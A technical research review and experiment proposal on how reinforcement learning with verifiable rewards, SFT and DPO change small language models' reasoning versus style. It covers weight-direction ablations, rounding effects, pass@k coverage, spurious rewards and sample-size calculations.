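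In one run after 40 steps, recovery was 17.7 per cent with only the six directions, 14.9 per cent with only the rest of the update and 29.3 per cent with both. The combined gain was 20.5 points, more than the 15.0 points from adding the separate gains. Longer answers and the diffuse part of the update seem to work together, perhaps because a model needs both the ability to detect an error and a long enough answer to correct it.

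### How rounding can hide the second part

Lin, Fang and Yan show that the obvious way to remove the six directions, subtracting them from the 32-bit weights and then rounding the result to bf16, can push the model backwards along those directions.

Suppose an update moves the model by 1.0 along a sensitive direction. Of this, 0.64 comes from weights that change enough to survive rounding, and 0.36 comes from many changes too small to survive. The subtraction is concentrated in a few weights, where it makes changes large enough to survive almost completely. After rounding, the movement along the direction is

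0.64 − 1.0 = −0.36,

instead of zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, the measured error was between −30 and −44 per cent of the original movement.

This error nearly hid the effect of the rest of the update. Models with the six directions removed in this way averaged 45.7 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the untrained model's 45.5. When the researchers adjusted the weights so that the rounded model did not move along the six directions, accuracy was 53.8 per cent. Adding the backward push to these corrected models lowered it to 44.7 per cent, which confirms that the push caused the loss. Storing the original 32-bit weights in 8-bit formats with different rounding points also restored most or all of the lost accuracy.

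### Coverage under different prompts

Lin, Fang and Yan report that, in another reply to Yue and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as a success only if a judge also found its reasoning valid, and that RLVR's advantage lasted at large k on this measure. To see whether the prompt could explain the disagreement, Lin, Fang and Yan tested their models with an empty thinking block and with normal thinking.

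The table gives pass@k on 250 of the harder MATH problems. The last column covers 50 problems that the untrained model had failed to solve in 64 attempts without thinking. It shows how many of them each model solved with valid reasoning in another 192 attempts.

| Model | Thinking allowed | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Hard problems, valid reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | 25.8 | 89.6 | 16 |
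| Six directions added | No | 47.5 | 91.2 | 56 |
| Everything else added | No | 39.1 | 88.4 | 20 |
| RLVR, 100 steps | No | 62.9 | 92.8 | 52 |
| Untrained | Yes | 61.4 | 92.8 | 50 |
| RLVR, 100 steps | Yes | 68.6 | 93.2 | 60 |

When a model answers without thinking, RLVR seems to more than triple the number of hard problems it can solve with valid reasoning, but letting the model think before any RLVR training gives almost the same increase. The first comparison also exaggerates the benefit of RLVR, because the researchers chose the problems based on where the untrained model failed without thinking.

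With a prompt that let both models think, RLVR improved pass@1 by 7.2 points but pass@256 by only 0.4. The trained model's 10-point lead on hard problems amounts to five problems, too few to rule out chance. The thinking prompt also came with a higher length limit, but counting only answers within the lower limit reduced the untrained model's scores only slightly, to 90.4 per cent for pass@256 and 46 per cent on hard problems. In this experiment, most of the apparent growth in coverage came from restoring thinking that the original prompt had suppressed. These figures come from one run of a small model, and much longer training could have a different effect.

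### Gains from unreliable rewards

A model can improve even when the reward is a poor measure of correctness. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite earlier evidence that spurious rewards, which don't track whether an answer is right, can strengthen behaviours learned in pretraining. Lin, Fang and Yan rewarded Qwen3-0.6B for matching the answer it gave most often to each problem before fine-tuning. That answer was right only 62.7 per cent of the time.

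Without correct rewards, single-attempt accuracy on held-out problems rose by 20.0 points in 40 steps. By step 100 the gain had fallen to 16.9 points, and pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, was 4.9 points below that of the untrained model because training had also reinforced common wrong answers. With correct rewards, accuracy rose by 32.5 points and pass@32 by 7.4. An early rise in single-attempt accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason better.

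The results also depend on the model. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the most sensitive direction mainly controlled whether the model put its answer in the required box. The model gained 3.5 points from a shift towards shorter, better-formatted answers. Under GRPO, it learned to use the box in 99.8 per cent of answers, but accuracy stalled at about 30 per cent. A distilled Llama model that had learned long reasoning behaved more like Qwen, gaining 8.4 points from a shift that lengthened its answers. Earlier training therefore seems to matter more than architecture, although the two Llama models also differed in size. Researchers who test a reward only on Qwen may credit the reward with an effect that comes from bringing out a habit Qwen already had.

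### Learning the form from wrong solutions

If reinforcement learning can build on existing ability, the solutions in the preceding SFT stage may not need to be correct. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this with OLMo 2 1B and GSM8K in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They inserted six kinds of error into the training solutions, such as a wrong operator or a missing step, and carried each error through to the end. They created 361 versions of the training data by varying the share of corrupted solutions, the position of the error and whether the final answer was right. They ran SFT on each version, followed by GRPO with correct rewards.

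As the share of corrupted solutions rose from zero to 100 per cent, average pass@2 after SFT fell from 43.6 to 13.8 per cent. After GRPO, it was about 60 per cent at every level of corruption. A model's accuracy after SFT was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy after GRPO.

The researchers then replaced the GSM8K solutions with very short additions, some of them wrong, such as "655 + 115 = 26":

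| Training before GRPO | Pass@2 after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0 |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7 |
| 8 short additions, correct | 60.9 |
| 8 short additions, wrong | 69.3 |

Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches form and that reinforcement learning independently discovers how to reason. The first claim fits the evidence well. The wrong additions contained no useful mathematics, but they showed the model where to put its working and its answer, and the scoring accepted only answers after an exact marker. Larger sets of short additions, right or wrong, also worked better than full GSM8K solutions. The 8-point advantage of wrong additions over correct ones in the smallest sets is harder to explain and may be chance.

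The results don't fully support the second half of the conclusion. With 32 attempts at each problem, the model trained by GRPO alone solved 80.1 per cent of the problems, and models trained from the other starting points solved less than 10 percentage points more. So even without SFT, the model could solve most of the problems some of the time. Learning the form made it much more consistent, and GRPO may have strengthened reasoning the model already had from pretraining instead of adding new reasoning.

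### How far this applies to preference tuning

These experiments don't establish what DPO adds, because RLVR can reinforce only solutions that the model already produces, whereas a DPO pair may contain a solution from a stronger model. Training on such pairs could widen coverage, as distillation did in Yue and colleagues' experiments. But training can also lower the DPO loss without making the preferred solution more likely.

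Like the majority-vote reward, preference labels can favour a common or appealing answer that is wrong. DPO on such labels might raise single-attempt accuracy while reducing coverage. Wu and colleagues observed that chat models tend to fall behind base models over many attempts, but this doesn't show whether DPO reduces coverage, because the comparison covers all of post-training.

Tülu 3 would be a good test case because DPO clearly raised its score on MATH and its developers released the models from just before and just after that stage. If the SFT model matched the DPO model after a few hundred attempts with the same prompt, greater reliability could explain the gain. If the DPO model still solved more problems, and its solutions were valid, that would suggest DPO had given it access to reasoning the SFT model seldom or never produced.

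## What experiment would tell a change in reasoning from a change in style?

Researchers could train a model on preferences that differ in one respect at a time, remove what each kind of training added, and retest the model with style held fixed. No published study appears to have done all of this, but methods for most of the steps exist.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to this experiment for preference tuning, but they used LoRA, and their two DPO runs did not separate facts, inferences and tool calls. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) removed parts of released models' fine-tuning updates and retested the models. They defined those parts by the singular directions of the pretrained weights and tested only mathematics.

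In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtracted the updates for ten skills from a robot-control model, one at a time, and measured all ten skills after each subtraction. For five skills, subtraction stopped the target skill and left the others partly working. For three, it failed to stop the target skill, and for the other two, it made every skill collapse. This full grid of tests has been run only for robots, and the proposal below adapts it to preference tuning.

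### Four sets of preference pairs

All four sets use questions about an invented world of people, employers and towns. Researchers first teach the model these facts through SFT and check that it can recall each one, so that a later wrong answer is unlikely to come from ignorance. They then write pairs that differ in only one respect:

| Set | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Style | The facts in a plain paragraph | The same facts under headings |
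| Fact | Ana Brel works in Torvik. | Ana Brel works in Osmer. (Osmer is her birthplace.) |
| Order of inference | Ana works for Lund. Lund belongs to Mirex. Mirex has its office in Torvik. | Ana works for Lund. Mirex has its office in Torvik. Lund belongs to Mirex. |
| Tool call | find_employer("Ana Brel") | find_birthplace("Ana Brel") |

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tests style by using DPO on pairs of answers that differ in their number of sections. Training the model to prefer the answer with more sections made it write many more of them, while reversing the labels or using pairs with equal numbers brought no gain. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tests facts by having GPT-4.1 rewrite a model's natural reply into two versions that are identical except for the answer. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) tests tool calls by changing only the tool's name and keeping each call's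 arguments.

No earlier experiment has varied only the order of inference. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) selected pairs of mathematical solutions in which one solution's steps followed from each other much better than the other's. The solutions in each pair also differed in wording and content, so putting the same sentences in a different order would be a cleaner test.

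Preference pairs made in the usual way differ in several ways at once. In Yuan's style pairs, for example, the rejected answers were also stripped of numbers and dates. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) used a model's own replies as rejected answers and found that about two-thirds of them had the facts right. Ordinary DPO made those correct replies less likely and did not improve accuracy. To fix this, they reversed the label on each pair that differed only in style and reduced its weight. With two style-only pairs for every factual one, a weight of one half makes the style signals cancel (1 − 2 × ½ = 0), at least at the start of training.

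Text that the preferred and rejected answers share before they diverge doesn't affect DPO's loss, because it adds the same amount to both log-probabilities. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) used this to teach style alone. It gave both answers the same written-out reasoning and discarded pairs whose length ratio fell outside 0.6 to 1.5.

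A further check comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. If a surface feature appears in a share p⁺ of preferred answers and, independently, in a share p⁻ of rejected ones, then a classifier that sees only this feature picks the preferred answer with accuracy

½ + ½ |p⁺ − p⁻|.

If 80 per cent of preferred answers use bullet points and 30 per cent of rejected answers do, a classifier that picks the preferred answer by bullet points alone is right 75 per cent of the time. It should score 50 per cent on every set except the style set. Researchers also need to check each type of question separately, since opposite biases in two types can cancel in the total.

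Such shortcuts may make training less effective. OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 points on average after training on preference pairs that many models had written and a judge had ranked. When one model wrote all the preferred answers and a smaller one wrote all the rejected answers, the average change was −0.1 points.

### Training the models and removing directions

Researchers train one copy of the model on each of the four sets and a fifth copy on all of them. They use full-parameter DPO with 32-bit weights, several random seeds, and control runs with half the labels swapped. OLMo 2 1B would be a good choice because its post-training data are public. The computing requirements are manageable for small models. Altaf fully fine-tuned a model half the size of OLMo 2 1B on a single 6-gigabyte graphics card.

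The swapped-label control matters because DPO can raise a model's scores without teaching it the difference the labels describe. Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer wrong solutions over right ones, and its average score in mathematics still rose slightly above the original 71.1 per cent.

Let ΔW be the update of the model trained on all four sets. For one of the single-set runs, let the columns of U and V be its k strongest output and input patterns in the same matrix. The edited update is

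ΔW − UUᵀΔWVVᵀ.

This removes the part of the combined update that responds to the run's input patterns and adds its output patterns. In the earlier example of two overlapping skills, it would reduce the response for skill A from 1.25 to 0, but the response for skill B only to 0.94. Removing the stronger singular direction of the combined update instead reduced both responses to 0.125.

Each removal needs two controls. One removes random mixtures of the combined update's own directions, with the same total energy. Purely random matrices would be too weak a control, as they were in Palit and colleagues' experiment. The other removes the leading directions of the half-swapped run, since Altaf's results suggest that any DPO run strengthens some of the same directions.

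Researchers should also try several values of k and choose one using questions excluded from the final scores. When Wang and colleagues raised the strength of their subtraction to 1.5, every skill failed, whichever one they had targeted. When they chose a strength for each skill, the five targeted skills still failed every time from new starting positions. The other skills kept an average of 52 per cent of their original success, with a range of 4 to 78 per cent.

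### What the results would look like

The grid below shows three possible outcomes for the style (S), fact selection (F), inference (I) and tool use (T) scores. Each number is the loss in points compared with removing random directions, assuming DPO on all four sets had added 10 points to each score it changed.

```
                    Distinct            Shared          Only style changed
Directions
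removed           S   F   I   T      S   F   I   T       S   F   I   T
Style            10   0   0   0     10  10  10  10      10   0   0   0
Fact              0  10   0   0     10  10  10  10       *   0   0   0
Inference         0   0  10   0     10  10  10  10       *   0   0   0
Tool call         0   0   0  10     10  10  10  10       *   0   0   0

* any loss, including none
```

If the sets' directions are distinct, removing one set's directions lowers the score only on that set's test. If the directions are shared, removing any set's directions lowers the scores on all the tests. If only style changed, the combined model would not have improved on the other three tests, so it would have no gains there to lose.

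General damage to the model can look like a shared direction, but comparing scores with the starting model's helps to tell them apart. Removing a shared direction should return all four scores to about their pre-DPO levels, whereas a damaged model would probably score below those levels and also predict ordinary text less well.

Real results would probably be less clear, because inference often depends on recalling the right facts. Removing the fact directions could lower the inference score even if the two kinds of training changed different directions. Researchers can reduce this problem by including the facts in the inference test's prompts. If the combined model's inference score rises, they can use pass@k to see whether it solves new problems or is just more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

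### Scoring reasoning with style held fixed

Testing a model on invented facts prevents it from relying on answers it learned in pretraining. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 20,000 biographies of fictional people, then taught the model some of the facts in training and supplied others in the prompt. After SFT on questions that combined the two sources, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 90 per cent of questions correctly when the chain of relations was familiar, 76 per cent when the chain combined familiar relations in a new way, and 18 per cent when it included a relation absent from the training questions. Testing only familiar chains would have hidden most of this weakness. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on fictional facts also improved performance on real questions.

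Testing a model on chains longer than any in its training makes it harder for the model to succeed by repeating a learned template. Cheng and colleagues didn't do this, since their chains had two to five links in both training and testing. *Composition-RL* does test on longer chains than it trains on. The proposed experiment could train on chains of two or three links and test on chains of four to six.

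If a judge has to grade the reasoning, another model should first rewrite all the answers in one style. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five language-model judges strongly preferred formatted text to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73 to 97 per cent of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57 per cent of the time.

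Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of two models in the same style. This reduced the excess credit that Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answers from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting can also show that style is not the problem. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes 72 student solutions that a judge had seriously misgraded. After the solutions were rewritten in a standard format, 88.9 per cent were still seriously misgraded.

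The rewriting model might correct mistakes, and the judge might grade only the final answer. Researchers can check for both by planting known errors. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) changed a number in the middle of a solution while leaving the final answer correct, or changed the final answer while leaving the reasoning intact. A useful judge should catch both kinds of error, before and after rewriting.

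Planted errors can also test the model itself. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes a set of 100 problems in which the model must continue from reasoning that contains one subtle mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted errors at five points in models' own correct solutions and sampled eight continuations from each.

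The models usually recovered, but paraphrasing their reasoning lowered accuracy, partly because the paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt such as "wait". Rewriting unfinished reasoning changes what the model does next, so researchers should rewrite answers only after the model has finished.

For tool use, a test can set a tool's output against the model's memory. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, asked models 542 factual questions, first without a tool and then with an output that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. These are the results for two measures, in per cent:

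| Model | Training | Kept its right answer when the tool was wrong | Followed the tool when only the tool was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 17.1 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 22.3 | 92.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None added | 9.2 | 86.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DPO | 18.6 | 86.5 |
| Mistral 7B | None added | 10.9 | 86.0 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 16.4 | 81.5 |
| Mistral 7B | SFT | 53.4 | 57.9 |

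The two measures have to be read together. After SFT, Mistral resisted wrong outputs much more often, but it also rejected many right ones, so it had mostly learned to distrust tools. DPO helped Llama and Gemma to resist wrong outputs with little or no such cost. (A fourth model, Qwen2.5 7B, hardly changed after DPO.)

All these tests should count format errors separately from content errors. Yuan asked a model to extract the section number, among other details, from financial filings. At one point in training, the model's accuracy was 61.6 per cent when scoring required an exact match, but 98.8 per cent when "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same answer.

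### How many questions the test needs

Suppose that two models answer separate samples of questions with accuracy near p. To detect a difference of δ between them, researchers need about

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

questions per model. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For a difference of 5 points around 60 per cent accuracy, n is 16 × 0.24 / 0.05², or about 1,500. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, enough to detect a difference of about 14 points.

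Giving both models the same questions reduces the number, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. If removing a direction breaks a share b of the answers and fixes a share c, researchers need about

n = 7.85 × (b + c − (b − c)²) / δ².

With 10 per cent broken and 5 per cent fixed, this comes to about 460 questions. The reduction depends on how similar the two models' answers are. If the answers were unrelated, the formula would again give about 1,500.

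*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a paired design, running the same 50 items with no edit, with a fitted activation direction removed, and with a random direction removed. It compared the results using McNemar's exact test, which counts only the items whose outcome changed. If eight answers change and all eight get worse, the probability of a result that one-sided by chance is 2 × (½)⁸, or 0.8 per cent. In one half of the experiment, removing the random direction changed the text of 42 of the 50 responses but preserved the behaviour under study, so it was a meaningful control.

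The zeros in the grid need a different test, because a small experiment can easily miss a real loss. Yuan decided in advance to count an ability as preserved only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for its change lay within 5 points of zero. The extraction task passed, with an average change of −0.55 points. A task requiring structured tool calls failed, although its average change was only −3.52 points. If the true change is zero and 15 per cent of answers differ between the two models, this test needs about 510 paired questions for an 80 per cent chance of passing.

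Sixteen cells also give sixteen chances of a false alarm. A standard correction for this would raise the number of questions needed from 460 to about 850, so 1,000 questions for each ability would be a reasonable target. But more questions can't make up for too few training runs. Yuan used eight seeds and required the average over seeds and the average over questions to pass separately.

### What could still mislead

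An edit can change a model's behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem for activation patching in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, though the model would answer "true" if it rose to 1.

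Patching either activation alone from a true statement into a false one has no effect. But patching along the direction halfway between them changes the activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model answers "true". This patch combines an unused signal with an inactive pathway, so a researcher might mistakenly conclude that the model uses this direction to judge truth.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that some intuitive and correct explanations also count as illusions under this definition. They argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The toy example is still possible, but by their argument a direction with an inactive component isn't necessarily a false explanation.

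Removing part of an update could mislead in a similar way if two parts normally cancel each other out. Deleting one would leave the other unopposed, so the model might lose an ability that neither part supports. Two other findings suggest caution. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reports that, in a small trained network, patching activations and removing weights at the same site gave different results. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, found that the steering vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly perpendicular to the features for the concepts they were meant to represent.

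Researchers can reduce these risks by adding the removed piece to the starting model to test whether it is sufficient as well as necessary. A piece that does nothing alone may still matter, as with the tail in Zhang and colleagues' Direct run. Researchers can also check whether the edited model's activations stay within the range that ordinary text produces.

Leakage can occur even with invented facts, because the training and test sets can share names or patterns. None of Yuan's 480 test prompts appeared in the training data, but at least 81 of the 160 extraction questions shared a company and a filing section with a preference pair. The proposed experiment should therefore keep some people, towns and relations entirely out of the preference data.

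Changes in answer length can look like a loss of reasoning. Qi and colleagues removed the part of each update that changes the strengths of the pretrained singular directions. In 24 of 25 cases, the model scored within 4.3 points of its result with the full update. The exception was a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points. Its answers contained "Wait" an average of 172 times instead of 46, and often switched approaches repeatedly without reaching a final answer.

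A drop like this could mean that the model lost a reasoning skill or only that it often fails to end its answers. Researchers should report the length of answers and the share left unfinished for every cell of the grid. They can then repeat the test with a higher length limit, and again with a prompt to give only the answer.
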